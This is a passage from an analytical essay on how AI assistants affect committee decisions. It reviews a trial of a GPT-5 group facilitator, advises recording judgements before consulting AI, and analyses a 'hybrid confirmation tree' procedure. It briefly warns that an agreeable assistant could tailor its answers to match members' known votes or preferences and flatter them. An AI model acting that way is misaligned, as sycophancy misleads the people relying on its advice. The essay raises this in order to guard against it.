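Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used AI in a more modest role. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. In this "hidden profile" task, all members saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others did not, for a total of ten. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but the members' own information pointed them to different candidates. The members discussed the choice by text for at least five minutes and then voted separately, knowing that they would earn a bonus only if all three picked the right candidate.

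The researchers randomly assigned the groups to have no facilitator, a facilitator that messaged each member privately, or one that messaged the whole group. The facilitator was GPT-5, and it worked in three steps:

1. It checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds.
2. It scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another option if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.
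3. If the best intervention scored above 70, it wrote the message and sent it, unless someone had posted in the meantime. In that case it started again.

GPT-5 never saw the candidates' ratings, so it knew only what members had typed.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the right candidate | 15 of 46 (33%) | 26 of 46 (57%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |
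| Private facts shared about the right candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of facts everyone knew, compared with no facilitator | – | 52% less | 38% less (not significant) |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate, compared with no facilitator | – | 57% more | 59% more |

Sharing more information and making better choices did not always go together. Only the groups that received public messages shared significantly more private facts about the right candidate, but the groups that received private messages chose just as well. Alsobay's earlier trial found more sharing but no reliable improvement in decisions. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people accept facts that went against their first choice, but this is a guess based on exploratory analysis.

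Some of the improvement may come from how the trial defined success. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, so a group in which two members chose the right candidate and one held out counted as a failure. Facilitated groups had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for any candidate, right or wrong. The facilitator may therefore have turned some correct majorities into unanimous votes, and a committee that decides by majority would gain less from that.

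A tool that brings people to agreement could also do harm when most of them are wrong. In this trial, the members started out favouring different candidates, whereas at the inspectorate one misleading note had pushed everyone the same way. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that the task would be harder if all the members initially leaned towards the same wrong candidate.

Still, all the facilitated groups shared one model and did better than groups without one, which is strong evidence that sharing a model need not make a group worse. The model's role probably made the difference. GPT-5 had no opinion of its own about the candidates to spread, unlike an assistant that every member asks for a verdict.

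The trial can't show which intervention helped, because most participants received both a summary and a devil's advocate message. People preferred the public facilitator on seven of eight measures, and the difference was not significant on the eighth, which was whether it raised useful alternatives or counterarguments. Some people who received private messages disliked that their teammates were being told something else. Since accuracy was the same, an institution might as well choose the public version.

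### Judging before asking

An institution could leave the assistant as it is and change when members consult it. The simplest way is to have them write down their own judgement first. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that used this step to help people rely on AI advice neither too much nor too little. Conlon and Schwardmann also had people state a leaning first, and Tsuchiya and Baba had them state a prediction, but they did so in every condition, so their results can't show whether this step helps.

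Recording judgements would be worthwhile even if it didn't change how people use the advice. In the committee of nine, the members' independent votes gave a better answer than copying the assistant did. A chair who has the original votes can still recover that answer after everyone has been persuaded. The votes should go to the chair or a secretary and not into the chat, where an agreeable assistant could adjust its answers to match them.

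The record would also show which members, if any, sincerely disagreed, so the committee could hear from one of them before assigning someone to dissent. At the inspectorate, it would have shown that one member opposed the plan on Monday. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand, although Stasser and Titus found no such benefit.

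The argument for keeping the leader's view out of the shared context is mostly inferred from the illustrative model of deference to a director and from Kumar and Chopra's experiments with trusted sources. Some evidence points the other way, since Alizadeh and colleagues barely changed their agents' estimates by telling them what to believe. Keeping the leader's view out would take little effort to try, but someone would have to rewrite the briefing note, and a neutral note could still leave out why complaints fell.

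The case for neutral questions rests on similar reasoning. A member could ask for the strongest reasons for and against inspecting by video, without revealing a preference or asking whether the plan is sound. This gives the assistant less opportunity to flatter the member, but it could make answers more uniform because the assistant would no longer adjust them to each person. That makes it more important for members to record their own views first.

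### A second person only when the first disagrees with the AI

Berger and colleagues tested the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure that saves people some time while keeping their judgements separate from the AI's. One person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let h be the chance that each person is right and m the chance that the AI is right. If all their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability:

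hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the second person sides with the correct answer. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the results are:

| | Chance of being right | Average number of people needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.0% | 0 |
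| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 2.4 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 1.4 |

The figure of 2.4 assumes that the third person votes only if the first two disagree.

Berger and colleagues then applied the rule to six existing collections of human and machine judgements, on skin cancer, faked videos, geopolitical forecasts and whether defendants would be arrested again. In all six, it was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was even more accurate in every collection. The main reason to keep people involved would then be accountability, since at least one person approves each decision, or doubt about whether the machine is equally good on the institution's own questions. Because these were reanalyses, nobody was working under the rule.

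The savings depend on people who have not consulted the AI. If the first person copies the AI's answer, there is never a disagreement, so nobody calls the second person. If the second person copies it, the AI's answer prevails in every disagreement. Either way, the procedure is right 80% of the time, the same as the AI alone, although its records show a human approving every decision.

This rule would not have stopped the inspectorate's video plan either. Suppose only one of the six members opposed the plan on Monday. If that member went first, the assistant would approve the plan and one of the five supporters would break the tie. If anyone else went first, the plan would pass at once. Berger and colleagues note that an institution can make the rule more cautious by changing how readily the machine approves plans. At the extreme, the machine rejects every plan, and a plan passes only if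 both people approve it. With two members chosen at random, that would have given the inspectorate a one in three chance of stopping the video plan, but it would also lead to more good plans being rejected.
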